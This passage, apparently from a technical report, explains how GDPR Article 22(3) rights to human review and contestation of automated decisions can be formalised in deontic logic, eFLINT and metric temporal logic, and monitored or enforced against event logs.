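| Power and liability | One party can change the other's legal position | Ana can create the lender's duty by asking, and the lender is exposed to this |
| Immunity and disability | One party cannot change the other's legal position | If the lender announces that it no longer accepts requests, Ana keeps her power |

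Hohfeld always described these positions as relations between two people. *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* (Markovich, 2019) quotes an example about a man who owns a salad and promises one person never to eat it. He loses the liberty to eat it with respect to that person but keeps it with respect to everyone else.

The right to obtain human intervention combines several of these positions. Ana has a power to request a review and, once she has used it, a claim to the review. She also has a claim that the lender consider what she says. Paragraph 3 words this as a right "to express" her point of view, but the provision would add nothing if it gave her only a liberty to write and the lender could ignore her letter, because she already had that liberty before the GDPR existed.

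Paragraph 3 also gives her a claim that does not depend on a request. The controller must "implement suitable measures", so it needs a review procedure in place before anyone asks for a review. Foodinho breached this duty. A regulator can establish such a breach without finding a rider whose request the company ignored.

Legislators often use one phrase for different legal positions. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) gives an example from Hungary, where citizens have a right to know what assets their politicians have declared. Citizens have a claim against members of parliament, who must publish their declarations whether or not anyone asks, but a power over local representatives, who must publish theirs only when a citizen asks. A program that checks whether a local representative has complied would need a record of citizens' requests as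 well as the declarations.

### What happens when someone breaks a duty

The operator *E*, "sees to it that", needs a subscript to show who is acting when more than one party can act. *E_lender p* means that the lender sees to it that *p* is true. The logicians Kanger and Lindahl developed the theory of normative positions, which combines this operator with duties and permissions to list the positions a party can occupy.

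The lender can see to it that Ana's refusal is reviewed, see to it that it is not reviewed, or do neither. Each option may be permitted or forbidden, but the rules must permit at least one, which leaves seven possible combinations. Before 10 March, the lender was allowed to review the refusal unasked or leave it alone, but it probably was not allowed to block reviews altogether, since it had to have a procedure for them. Once Ana asked, the lender had to see to it that the review took place.

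A list like this does not record to whom the lender owes the review. Markovich, building on earlier work by Makinson and others, adds both parties to the duty operator. *O_lender→Ana* means that the lender has a duty towards Ana, and *CR_Ana* means that Ana has a claim:

```
CR_Ana E_lender Reviewed(r)   ↔   O_lender→Ana E_lender Reviewed(r)
```

The two sides describe the same relation, from Ana's end and from the lender's. To describe what makes the duty a legal one, Markovich uses the consequences of breaking it:

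```
O_lender→Ana E_lender Reviewed(r)
    ↔   □( ¬E_lender Reviewed(r)  →  CR_Ana E_court E_lender Compensated(r) )
```

The sign □ means "it is legally necessary that". The lender owes Ana a review exactly when it is legally necessary that its failure to provide one gives her a claim against the courts. The courts would then have to see to it that the lender compensates her. Compensation is meant broadly and could include a late review as well as money.

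Without □, the formula would imply absurd duties. Suppose the lender sends Ana a birthday card. The statement "if the lender does not send a card, Ana has a claim against the courts" is then true in ordinary logic because its condition is false, so the lender would have had a duty to send the card.

Markovich reads the failure in the formula as one that a court has established. A log that shows no review is therefore evidence of the failure, and a judge could still reject that evidence. The formula also leaves out Ana's power to sue, partly because authorities sometimes start proceedings themselves and partly because some people, such as children, have claims they cannot enforce on their own.

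### What happens when someone lacks a power

Markovich describes powers by their consequences too. For Ana's request, a simplified version is:

```
P_Ana→lender E_Ana Requested(r)
    ↔   □( E_Ana Requested(r)  →  O_lender→Ana E_lender Reviewed(r) )
```

Ana has the power exactly when her request would necessarily create the duty. Markovich's full formula also covers acts that remove duties and acts that create or remove further powers.

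The two kinds of right differ in that someone who breaks a duty can expect a sanction, while an act done without the necessary power has no legal effect. Markovich could sign a witnessed document giving Trump Tower to the reader, but the tower would still belong to its owner. Similarly, if Ana's neighbour, without her authority, asked the lender to review her refusal, the neighbour would break no rule, but the lender would not owe anyone a review.

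Ana's own request would also create no duty to review if an employee had really decided her application. Article 12(4) would still require the controller to explain why it did not act on the request. Her power to obtain an answer is therefore wider than her power to obtain a review. A program should check for an answer to every request from a data subject, but for a review only when the other conditions hold.

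Markovich acknowledges that the formula for power allows "trivial" powers. If the law required a review of every refusal, whether or not anyone asked, the part after □ would always be true, so Ana's request would count as exercising a power even though it changed nothing.

Adding time solves this. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, approximate a power as the possibility of bringing about a new duty at the next moment. They write *[Ana]* for "Ana sees to it that", ◇ for "it is possible that" and *X* for "at the next moment". To exclude trivial powers, an encoder can add that there is no duty yet:

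```
¬O_lender [lender] Reviewed(r)   ∧   ◇ [Ana] X O_lender [lender] Reviewed(r)
```

Their logic is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always work out whether a formula is valid. But they point out that ◇ refers to what someone can physically do. If Ana were in hospital and unable to write, the formula would imply that she lacks a power the law still gives her. They suggest an alternative that specifies only what would follow if she asked, much like Markovich's formula.

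### Who has to do the reviewing

Article 22(3) requires human intervention "on the part of the controller". The formula *O_lender→Ana E_lender Reviewed(r)* captures this by requiring the lender to see to it that the refusal is reviewed. If a consumer organisation examines Ana's file and publishes its opinion, someone has reviewed the refusal, but the lender has not seen to it, so its duty remains. If the lender hires an outside firm to carry out the review, the lender may well have seen to it.

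The formula does not capture the requirement that a human do the reviewing. Suppose the lender sends Ana's application to a second program, which checks the first program's result and confirms it. The lender has seen to it that the refusal gets a review, so according to the formula it has fulfilled its duty. The encoder could try adding a person *h* who acts for the lender:

```
O_lender→Ana E_lender ∃h ( Human(h) ∧ ActsFor(h, lender) ∧ E_h Reviewed(r) )
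```

This excludes a review that starts without anyone's help. But if an employee presses a button that starts the second program, the employee has arguably seen to it that the refusal gets a review. The operator *E* identifies who brings about a result and ignores how they do it. To exclude the button, the formula has to describe what the person does:

```
O_lender→Ana E_lender ∃h ( Human(h) ∧ ActsFor(h, lender) ∧ Assesses(h, r) ∧ CanChange(h, r) )
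```

A lender that delegates the whole review to a program has not fulfilled this duty, no matter who starts the program. An employee could use software to find documents, as long as the employee personally assesses the case. Someone has to decide whether the employee has done so, and the AEPD recommends looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An encoder could turn each of these into a further predicate.

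The second formula also contains one "sees to it that" (stit) inside another, which causes a problem in standard stit logic. In this logic, an agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every future compatible with the agent's present choice. Different agents choose independently, so every combination of their choices is possible. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) shows that "agent 1 sees to it that agent 0 sees to it that *p*" is then equivalent to "*p* is inevitable".

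The lender could therefore never see to it that an independent employee carries out a review, unless the review was going to happen anyway. Replacing *E_h* with *Assesses* does not help if the employee can still choose not to assess the case. Markovich's *E* avoids the problem because it is weaker, requiring only that whatever someone sees to is true and that logically equivalent descriptions of it are interchangeable. Alternatively, an encoder could treat what employees do at work as the lender's own acts, since a company can act only through others.

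### Running the rules as a program

These formulas describe what follows from a request, but a controller also needs software that follows each case as it develops. van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *eFLINT*, present a programming language for this purpose, based on Hohfeld's relations. An eFLINT program declares four kinds of thing:

- Facts are statements that are true or false at a given moment.
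- Acts have an actor and a recipient, and they create or end facts and duties.
- Events change the situation without an actor, such as the passing of a deadline.
- Duties have a holder, a claimant and conditions under which they count as violated.

A user then enters what happened, step by step, and the program updates the situation and reports violations. In the paper's introductory example, a child asks a parent for help with homework, which creates a duty for the parent. The parent helps only after the homework is due, so the program reports a violated duty, even though both were entitled to do what they did.

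The researchers tested the language on two parts of the GDPR in a project with the banks ABN AMRO and ING, which wanted to share customer data to improve their risk assessments. Article 6(1)(a) lets a controller process personal data with the person's consent. When a customer consents, the code creates a fact that links the customer, the bank and a purpose. The bank may collect data only if this fact exists and the data are accurate for the purpose. The code leaves out the other legal grounds in Article 6, so on its own it would report a violation when a bank lawfully relied on a contract.

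Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and it is structured like the right to human intervention. The customer has a power to demand a correction if someone is processing inaccurate data about them on the bank's behalf. Using the power creates a duty for the bank, which the bank can end once everyone who processes the data for it uses accurate data. The duty is violated if there is "undue delay", but the program does not determine when a delay becomes undue. A person or a timer outside the program has to report this.

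If someone performs an act whose conditions do not hold, eFLINT reports a violation. That suits a bank that collects data without consent. It does not suit the neighbour's letter, which breaks no rule and simply has no effect. The code below is an original sketch in the style of the GDPR case study, which does not cover Article 22, and nobody has run it. It lets anyone send a request and attaches the conditions to the effect instead:

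```
Fact subject
Fact controller
Fact decision
Fact reviewer
Fact entitled      Identified by subject * controller * decision
Fact overdue       Identified by subject * controller * decision
Fact human-review  Identified by reviewer * controller * decision

Act request-review
  Actor         subject
  Recipient     controller
  Related to    decision
  Creates       (review-duty() When entitled())
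  Holds when    True

Duty review-duty
  Holder        controller
  Claimant      subject
  Related to    decision
  Violated when overdue()

Act report-review
  Actor         controller
  Recipient     subject
  Related to    decision, reviewer
  Terminates    (review-duty() When human-review())
  Holds when    True
```

The fact *entitled* stands for the conditions of Article 22(3), including that the decision was about the person asking. The fact *human-review* stands for the conditions on the reviewer in the last formula above. Working through the code by hand gives these results:

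| What happens | Fact entered | Lender's duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour asks for a review of Ana's refusal | None | None |
| Ana asks on 10 March | *entitled* | Review owed |
| The lender reports a review by a second program | None | Still owed |
| The lender reports the employee's review on 2 April | *human-review* | Ended |
| The lender reports the same review | None | Still owed |

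The employee does the same thing in the last two rows, which differ only in whether somebody has decided that 40 seconds with the file counted as a human review.

Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025) report in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* on 11 systems built with eFLINT by 2025. Students, researchers and companies built them, and an industrial partner maintains one as a working service. Van Binsbergen and colleagues say that the language suits software experts rather than lawyers, and that people will still disagree about how to interpret a rule and classify the facts. They intend lawyers to use a simpler notation, FLINT, with eFLINT running underneath.

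A system for handling applications to a public office may be the closest to Ana's situation. *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025) applies eFLINT to requests for relief from municipal taxes and sets out powers and duties for each step. Once an applicant has supplied enough information, such as income and age, the program can show which duties exist and what each party can do next.

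*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes a GDPR system built with the language that controls access to personal data, but its implementation does not use duties. Software can block unlawful access by checking permissions alone, but it must also track duties to detect that a lender has failed to carry out a review.

### When the lender does not honour the request

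If the lender had never replied to Ana, she would still have a claim to a review, and she might also be entitled to something for the breach. Contrary-to-duty obligations, like the robot's duty to move the cube out of the forbidden cell, concern what the party at fault must do next. *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, a paper by Dong, van der Torre and Yu for the 2025 JURIX conference on legal knowledge systems, starts instead from what the other party can claim or do.

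They use the example of a tenant who misses the due date for rent. Under an automatic regime, the landlord immediately has a claim to a late fee. Under a regime based on recognition, the landlord has only a power to declare a breach, and the tenant owes no fee until the landlord uses it. The parties can also revise the duty, for instance by moving the due date to the tenth of the month, and then there is no breach to declare.

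The parties can revise a month's duty only before the landlord declares a breach of it. After a revision, the landlord can no longer declare a breach of the original duty. A recognised exception, such as an event outside the tenant's control, prevents the landlord from declaring any breach.

If the automatic regime applied to Ana, a program could report what the lender owed her as soon as the deadline passed. Under the other regime, the lender would owe nothing extra until she declared a breach. A lender whose customers rarely declared breaches would owe few remedies, however many requests it ignored.

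The GDPR does not fit either regime neatly, because a regulator can find a violation even if Ana does nothing. The model gives the power of recognition only to the person whose right is at stake, so anyone encoding the GDPR would have to add the regulator as a third party with its own power. The model also lets the parties change a duty together after the due date, whereas under the GDPR the lender extends its deadline alone and has to do so within the first month.

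Dong and colleagues also describe programs that would choose between these options on behalf of the parties. In their example, a municipality is late paying a contractor for renovating a park. The contractor's program gives numerical weights to reasons such as cash flow and keeping services running. With these weights, a 30-day extension ranks above both claiming compensation and waiting. The program then compares the 30-day extension with a 14-day one, classes both as permissible, and selects 14 days as fairer to the contractor. Different weights could reverse the result. A program that acted for Ana in this way might give up her claim because somebody had set the weight for good relations with lenders too high.

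The paper specifies the model's language but leaves its semantics, which would determine when each formula is true, to future work. A theorem prover therefore cannot yet test whether the rules have the consequences the researchers intend.

### The right to contest

Article 22(3) lists the right to contest the decision separately from human intervention. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that contesting must therefore require more than human intervention. The word "contest" comes from the Roman *litis contestatio*, the stage of a trial at which the parties fixed the terms of their dispute before a judge decided it. On this view, Ana is entitled to be heard, to present evidence and to receive an impartial decision. If an employee checked that the system had worked properly and confirmed the refusal without any exchange with her, that might satisfy a request for human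 intervention but not her right to contest.

A formal model of this right needs at least the grounds of the challenge, a reply to each of them, and the possibility of a different outcome. Let *g* be one of Ana's grounds, such as "my payslip shows a higher income than the one you used":

```
Contests(Ana, r, g)   →   O_lender→Ana E_lender Answers(g)
Contests(Ana, r, g)   →   ◇ Changed(r)
```

If the lender only writes "we have confirmed our decision", it has not answered the ground about the payslip. A program could check that the reply mentions every ground, but a person would have to judge whether it deals with them properly. The second line means that the refusal can change but does not have to. A file containing only the confirmed refusal would not show whether a change was possible.

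Impartiality is harder to add because the reviewer has to act for the lender, which is a party to the dispute. An encoder could require that the reviewer did not design the scoring system and earns no bonus for refusals. These conditions would make the reviewer more independent, but probably not as independent as a judge.

Sarra also notes that human intervention could use up the right to contest. After an employee has reviewed the refusal, one could argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that the safeguards in paragraph 3 have therefore lapsed. Sarra avoids this by treating the safeguards as progressively stronger, so that using a weaker one leaves the stronger ones available.

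In a formal model, the answer depends on what *r* refers to. If it refers to the refusal of 1 March, *Solely(r)* stays true whatever happens later, and Ana can still contest the refusal. If the encoder treats the employee's confirmation as a new decision that replaces the old one, *Solely* is false for the new decision and Ana loses the right.

The lender might also use a program to answer Ana's challenge. Sarra finds nothing in the text of Article 22 that logically prevents this. The program's ruling would be another automated decision, but one of the exceptions, such as consent, might permit it. Ana could contest that ruling before another program, and so on, until she expressly asked for a human. Sarra doubts, however, that statistical methods can properly handle a defence based on one person's situation. An encoder who agrees must also require a human in the rule about *Answers*, because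 the word "contest" does not imply one.

These problems arise partly because controllers often add a way to challenge decisions after they have built the system. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) proposes "contestability by design", which treats the ability to challenge decisions as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. Almada argues that a right to human intervention is not enough on its own, because people may lack the information they need to use it and the human reviewer may introduce new biases. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada's minimum standard, under which systems must let "users and third parties" effectively seek human intervention. This is wider than Article 22(3), which gives that power only to the data subject, and it might cover a third party such as Ana's neighbour.

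The same paper cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no response. A formula would correctly assign these people a power to appeal, if the rules gave them one, but it would not show that they had no practical way to use it.

Part of Almada's proposal suits model checking, in which a program explores the situations that a design allows. The design could be required to provide, after every automated refusal, some sequence of steps that leads to a person who can change the decision. Suppose the lender's online form asks for a reference number that its refusal letters do not contain. If the model includes the form and the letters, the program would show that Ana cannot get past the first page, and the lender could correct the design before refusing anyone.

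Other parts are harder to express this way. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, describes contestability by design as a form of participatory design, in which people likely to be affected by a system help to shape it. A lender could record that it met with loan applicants, but the record would not show whether it took their advice. There is also little practical experience to draw on, since Yurrita and colleagues note that most earlier research on contestable AI is theoretical.

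## Deadlines and records: checking the right against an event log

Ana's request gave the lender a duty with a deadline. The eFLINT sketch could report a missed deadline only after somebody entered the fact *overdue*. Temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events, lets a program detect a missed deadline from the lender's records.

*Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a literature review, describes two main families of logical languages for compliance rules: temporal logics, and deontic and defeasible logics. Linear temporal logic seems to be the most popular language, although researchers disagree about how well it suits compliance. It can express that a review must follow a request, but its basic form has no clock and no variables for people, so it cannot express that Ana must get an answer within a month.

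### Events, people and time limits

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds both. "Metric" means that it measures time, and "first-order" means that it has the quantifiers ∀ and ∃, written here as FORALL and EXISTS. An event consists of a name and some data. For example, *request(17, Ana, r)* means that Ana sent request number 17 about refusal *r*. A log is a sequence of such events with their times, and a formula is true or false at each point in the log. These operators connect the points:

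- ALWAYS φ means that φ is true now and at every later point.
- EVENTUALLY[0,31d] φ means that φ is true at some point from now until 31 days from now.
- ONCE φ means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier point.
- φ SINCE ψ means that ψ was true at some point, and φ has been true at every point after that, up to now.

The following formula requires a review by an authorised person and a reply to the data subject:

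```
ALWAYS FORALL q, p, d.
  request(q, p, d) IMPLIES
    EVENTUALLY[0,31d] (
      reply(q, p) AND
      ONCE EXISTS h. ( review(h, q, d) AND
                       ( NOT withdraw(h) SINCE authorise(h) ) ) )
```

For every request *q* from a person *p* about a decision *d*, the lender must reply to *p* within 31 days. By then, some employee *h* must have reviewed the decision. The lender can grant and withdraw the authority to change decisions, so *h* must have held it during the review. Because the formula includes the request number, an old review does not count towards a new request. Because it includes *p*, a letter to another customer does not count as a reply to Ana. The formula is an original sketch and covers only requests that create a duty to review.

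Suppose the lender gave an employee, E7, authority over loan decisions on 5 January. The relevant part of its log is:

```
5 January    authorise(E7)
10 March     request(17, Ana, r)
2 April      review(E7, 17, r)
2 April      reply(17, Ana)
```

At the entry for 10 March, the monitor sets *q* to 17, *p* to Ana and *d* to *r*. The formula requires a reply to Ana by 10 April, and the monitor finds one on 2 April, after 23 days. Searching back from that reply, it finds E7's review on the same day and the grant of authority in January, with no withdrawal in between. The formula is true, so there is no violation. On 20 March the monitor could not have reached a verdict, because the lender had not yet replied but still had time.

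Now suppose E7 reviews the refusal on 2 April but the lender does not write to Ana until 20 April, 41 days after her request. No reply falls within the period, so the formula is false for request 17. A monitor that reads the log as it grows would report the violation once an entry showed that 10 April had passed, which could be more than a week before the letter went out. The late letter does not remove the violation. Splitting the formula into separate rules for the review and the reply could also show the lender which step it had missed.

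### Duties without a deadline

If the encoder left out the 31 days and wrote only EVENTUALLY, the monitor could never report a violation, because every log it reads is finite and could continue with the missing reply. Even if the lender left Ana's request unanswered for ten years, a reply the next day would still make the formula true.

Arfelt, Basin and Debois encountered this problem in *Monitoring the GDPR* with the rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. Their formula requires anyone who collects data to delete them eventually, so no finite log can violate it. A ban on using data after deleting them is easier to monitor, because a single log entry is enough to detect a violation.

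The phrase "without undue delay" doesn't specify a time limit that can be encoded, so a monitor has to rely on the one-month limit. A lender that answered every request on the last day would pass, even if it could easily have answered many of them in a week. A program could still list open requests by age so that a person could decide which had waited too long.

### Calendar months and extensions

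Arfelt and colleagues use a 30-day limit for access and erasure requests. For Ana's request, that limit would end on 9 April, so a monitor would wrongly report a reply on 10 April as late. For a request made on 10 February, the month ends on 10 March, usually 28 days later, so the monitor would accept a reply that was two days late.

Under the EU's general rules on time limits, set out in a 1971 regulation, a month that runs from 31 January ends on the last day of February. If the last day of a period is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period continues until the end of the next working day. Heydari and Leowald's proposed formal language includes date arithmetic with explicit rounding rules, so whoever encodes a deadline has to state what happens when a month has no 31st.

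The calendar can also stay outside the formula. A separate program could add an entry *month1(q)* to the log at the end of the first month after request *q*, and *month3(q)* at the end of the third, which is the latest date an extension allows. Let *Answered(q, p, d)* stand for everything inside the brackets after EVENTUALLY in the first formula. The rules are then:

```
ALWAYS FORALL q, p, d.
  ( month1(q) AND ONCE request(q, p, d) )
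      IMPLIES ( ONCE Answered(q, p, d) OR ONCE extend(q, p) )

ALWAYS FORALL q, p, d.
  ( month3(q) AND ONCE request(q, p, d) )
      IMPLIES ONCE Answered(q, p, d)
```

If the lender writes to Ana on 8 April to extend the deadline, the first rule is satisfied, and a reply on 20 April is within the new limit of 10 June. If the lender writes on 12 April, the entry *month1(17)* is already in the log and the monitor reports a violation. The monitor cannot check whether the extension was justified, because a person has to judge whether the request was complex enough. If the calendar program fails to write *month1(17)*, the first rule has nothing to check and the monitor reports no violation.

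### Which articles a monitor can check

Arfelt and colleagues sorted the GDPR's 99 articles by whether a program could check them against a log. Some articles belong to more than one group because their paragraphs differ in whether they can be checked this way.

| Group | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to one organisation's compliance | Powers of the regulators | They set up the legal framework |
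| Unrelated to what systems do | Appointing a data protection officer | They concern how the organisation works |
| Requiring interpretation | Accuracy of data; Article 22 | They do not directly describe system actions, and many regulate content |
| Formalised | Consent, access, erasure, objection | One observable action requires or rules out another |

Two rules in the last group, on collecting no more data than necessary and on deleting it in time, were impossible to monitor because they have no deadline.

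Arfelt and colleagues list Article 22 under the name "Profiling". They explain the group as a whole but not why Article 22 belongs in it. The classification seems right for paragraph 1, since no log entry can show whether a refusal had a significant effect. It is less convincing for paragraph 3, because they formalise the right of access even though it also includes requirements about content. The monitor checks that the company granted access, and a human auditor checks the content. The formula for Ana's request divides the checks in the same way.

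If a company has sent someone a copy of their data, an auditor can compare the copy with the company's database. Human intervention is harder to audit because a review may leave behind only a date, a name and the word "confirmed".

### The Dreyer log

Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which awards grants to promote the legal and architectural professions. The log contained 12,151 events about 587 applications from December 2013 to June 2015, before the GDPR applied.

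Nobody had designed the log for this purpose, so it had no entries such as "consent" or "delete". The researchers used their knowledge of the foundation's procedures to translate its entries into those terms. They translated "application received" as consent, for example, because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a box. They then gave the translated log to MonPoly, a monitor for MFOTL, which checked it almost instantly and found 17 violations:

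- In seven cases, the foundation had an applicant's bank account number before it approved the grant, so it had no legal ground for using the number yet.
- In one case, it paid out money without any recorded approval.
- In eight cases, an applicant withdrew an application and the foundation never deleted it.
- In one case, it recorded a payment after it had marked the application as complete, which the researchers had translated as deletion of the data.

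The last violation may be only late bookkeeping, but the eight missing deletions suggest that the foundation had no procedure for withdrawn applications. Arfelt and colleagues point out that even the small mistakes violate the letter of the GDPR.

The results depend heavily on the translation. The researchers also entered a deletion whenever the foundation told an applicant about a rejection, assuming that the file was then deleted. If the staff had sent the letter and kept the file, MonPoly would have reported nothing. The log also contained no access requests, so the study could not test the rule that most resembles Ana's right to a review.

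### From monitoring to enforcement

An enforcer is a program that tries to prevent violations, such as a late answer to Ana, by sending commands to the system it watches, whereas a monitor only reports them. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, distinguish three kinds of event. An enforcer can suppress some events, such as a use of someone's data, by blocking the output. It can cause others, such as the deletion of a record, by instructing the database. It can only observe the rest, such as a person's request.

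When someone asks a company to erase their data, the enforcer could order the deletion at once or wait until just before the deadline. Hublet and colleagues call these the "zealous" and "lazy" approaches, and think the zealous one may be closer to the spirit of "without undue delay". Deleting data immediately has almost no drawback, but requiring an immediate human review would probably make the review worse.

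Hublet and colleagues tested their system on a microblogging site, a conference manager and a health records manager. Each needed between 16 and 47 lines of extra code for privacy, though the developers had to run the applications in a special environment that tracks where personal data go. Ordinary operations took up to about ten times as long as without enforcement, but still less than 75 milliseconds, which users would hardly notice. The system enforces, or at least provides a starting point for enforcing, a set of GDPR articles that does not include Article 22. These articles appear in 66% of the violations in a public database of GDPR fines, a figure the researchers treat as a rough upper limit on the system's coverage.

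They also corrected two errors in the formulas of Arfelt and colleagues. One formula did not link data to the person who had supplied them, so one user's consent could justify the use of another user's data. Another let a company override an objection by claiming the same legal ground again. A monitor using these formulas would have missed these violations by the company.

That enforcer acts only when something happens in the system, so if nothing happens on the day of a deadline, it does not act. In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues present EnfGuard, which can act at any time. It keeps a list of duties with deadlines, removes those that new events fulfil, and causes the required event if a deadline is about to pass. It could enforce all 39 policies in their tests, and all but one in real time. WhyEnf, the earlier tool from *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*,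 supported 17 of them. On six GDPR policies and a year of records from a job application system, EnfGuard's longest delay was three milliseconds, which is fast enough for a right with a one-month deadline.

### From the law to a particular system

These projects enforced selected rules that researchers had written for the purpose. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, started instead from DAPRECO, a collection of formulas that covers most of the regulation. They converted 966 of its formulas into MFOTL and then examined those for seven articles, including Article 12 but not Article 22.

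Hublet and colleagues found many errors, including one in a formula that legal experts had already validated. In the DAPRECO version of Article 7(1), the controller had to be able to demonstrate consent only if the person consented at the exact moment when the controller processed the data. The rule would not have covered someone who had consented the day before. Adding ONCE before the consent event corrected the error. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed it because nobody had documented what the predicates meant and because the original logic represented time in a complicated way. Their study was preliminary and involved no legal experts.

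The paper sets four requirements for a specification of this kind. An enforcer must be able to enforce it, the system must report events accurately and carry out commands, the formulas must be faithful to the law, and both lawyers and programmers must be able to understand them. A program can check only the first requirement.

Even in a faithful formula, terms such as "consent" and "human review" still have to be connected to the buttons, database fields and user accounts in a company's software. Lex is a language for writing legal rules that compile to MFOTL, and *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language* (Degelo, 2025) adds refinement to it for this purpose. Experts write a general version of the law once, and developers add a short file that connects its terms to their own system.

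Degelo's example is the EU's rule on marketing emails, applied to Pretix, a ticket-selling platform. The general version requires "marketing consent", which the file for the platform defines as consent that the customer has given and not withdrawn. The file also assumes that the platform never sends faxes, so the rules about faxes don't matter. Developers may make an obligation stricter, for instance by allowing marketing emails only to adults, but the compiler prevents them from weakening it. The main practical difficulty was that checking frequently used parts of the software caused long delays, which Degelo reduced by storing recent answers.

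A general rule for Article 22(3) could use the event *review(h, q, d)*, which each controller could define for its own software. One lender might require an employee to open the file, read any new documents and record a reason, while another might require only the first step. Lex could accept both definitions because, as Degelo acknowledges, it cannot ensure that a refinement preserves the meaning of the law.

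### What an enforcer can do for a human review

For the right to human intervention, the different kinds of event might look like this:

| Event | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|
| The data subject asks for a review | Observe it |
| An employee assesses the case | Observe the record of it |
| The system sends a letter confirming the decision | Suppress it |
| A scheduled suspension takes effect | Suppress it |
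| A reminder goes to the reviewer | Cause it |
| The case moves to another reviewer | Cause it |

The lender could use an enforcer to stop any letter confirming a refusal until the log contains a review:

```
ALWAYS FORALL q, p, d.
  confirm(q, p, d) IMPLIES ONCE EXISTS h. review(h, q, d)
```

A platform could also hold back the decision itself. Suppose it plans to close a driver's account in 14 days, and the driver asks for a review on the third day. An enforcer could postpone the closure until someone records a review. Article 22 does not expressly require this, but the delay would let the driver keep earning in the meantime. If the platform held back every closure until an employee had considered it, even when the driver had not asked for a review, that human involvement, if genuine, would take the decision outside Article 22.

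The deadline is harder to enforce. Hublet, Lima and colleagues give the example of a rule that every event A must be followed by an event B within 30 units of time. An enforcer can guarantee this by causing B. In Ana's case, A is the request and B is the review, which the enforcer cannot cause because no command can make an employee think about a payslip.

A developer might still label the review as an event that the enforcer can cause, so that the tool accepts the rule. If nobody had reviewed Ana's refusal by the deadline, the enforcer would order the system to produce a review. The system could respond only by running another program or by logging a review that never happened. The log would then satisfy the formula, and Ana would be worse off than with an ordinary monitor, which would have reported the missed deadline.

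It would be safer to give the enforcer an alternative that software can carry out:

```
ALWAYS FORALL q, p, d.
  request(q, p, d) IMPLIES
    EVENTUALLY[0,31d] ( (EXISTS h. review(h, q, d)) OR lift(d) )
```

If nobody reviews a suspension in time, the enforcer lifts it. The driver still has not received the review the law requires, but the platform can no longer benefit from ignoring the request. A lender is unlikely to accept the same rule for loans, since it would have to lend money whenever its staff fell behind. It could instead use reminders and reassign overdue requests, which would make a review more likely but not guarantee one.

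### Who writes the log

All these checks treat the log as true. In Ana's case, the lender writes the log and benefits if it shows no violation.

Some errors are accidental. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues study instrumentation, the code that connects a system's actions to the events an enforcer receives. They cite the 2022 breach at Optus, an Australian telecoms company, in which an attacker stole data on about a third of the country's population. Optus had an access control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old interface to the data never called it. The researchers' model therefore represents the system's actions separately from the events it reports, and they give conditions under which the two correspond. For example, software should record consent only when a user gives it.

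The lender's software could have a similar gap. If it logs requests made through the online form, but Ana sends a letter that nobody enters, the log contains no request. Every formula in this section is then true, however long she waits.

A false review entry is harder to detect, because it can be identical to a genuine one. The entry *review(E7, 17, r)* for 2 April would look the same whether E7 had studied the payslip for half an hour or opened the file for 40 seconds. It would also look the same if a script had used E7's account, or if a manager had added it in May with an April date. A monitor can reject an entry with an empty reasons field, but it would accept "file reviewed, decision confirmed" even if the lender's form inserted those words automatically.

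Signed and independent records would help with some of these problems:

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| E7's digital signature on the entry | A change to the entry after signing | A signature without a review, or a script with access to E7's key |
| A time stamp from an outside service | An entry added in May with an April date | A false entry made on 2 April |
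| A regular copy of the log held by an outsider | Later deletions and changes | Events that the lender never recorded |
| A separate log of who opens files | A review entry for a file that nobody opened | An open file that nobody read |
| Ana's own proof of sending her request | A request missing from the lender's log | What happened inside the lender's office |

A monitor can compare such records automatically. The following rule requires E7, or any other reviewer, to have opened the file on the day of the review or the day before:

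```
ALWAYS FORALL h, q, d.
  review(h, q, d) IMPLIES ONCE[0,1d] open(h, d)
```

The comparison is more reliable if different organisations keep the two records, since a lender that controls both can alter them to match. Ana's proof of sending is useful for this reason, although a regulator would see it only if she complained. More detailed records mean closer surveillance of employees such as E7, whose working habits are personal data too.

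## What makes a human review meaningful, and how that could be tested

The lender's log shows that employee E7 reviewed Ana's refusal on 2 April, but not whether E7 considered her payslip. Regulators expect human involvement in a decision to be "meaningful", which means more than a token gesture. Article 22 does not contain that standard, so anyone who wants to test a review must first break "meaningful" down into conditions.

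### What regulators look for

Under the ICO's draft guidance, people are meaningfully involved in a decision if they assess it while they can still affect the result, can influence that result, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. The organisation should record their involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful even though the system collected all the evidence.

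The Dutch authority's consultation text, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, covers similar topics under the headings of people, technology, process and governance. It goes further on information, because facts the algorithm never received often expose its mistake. A misplaced comma can make a payment look like fraud. Software may flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late when the worker was at the dentist. A reviewer who has only the algorithm's inputs would probably repeat the error.

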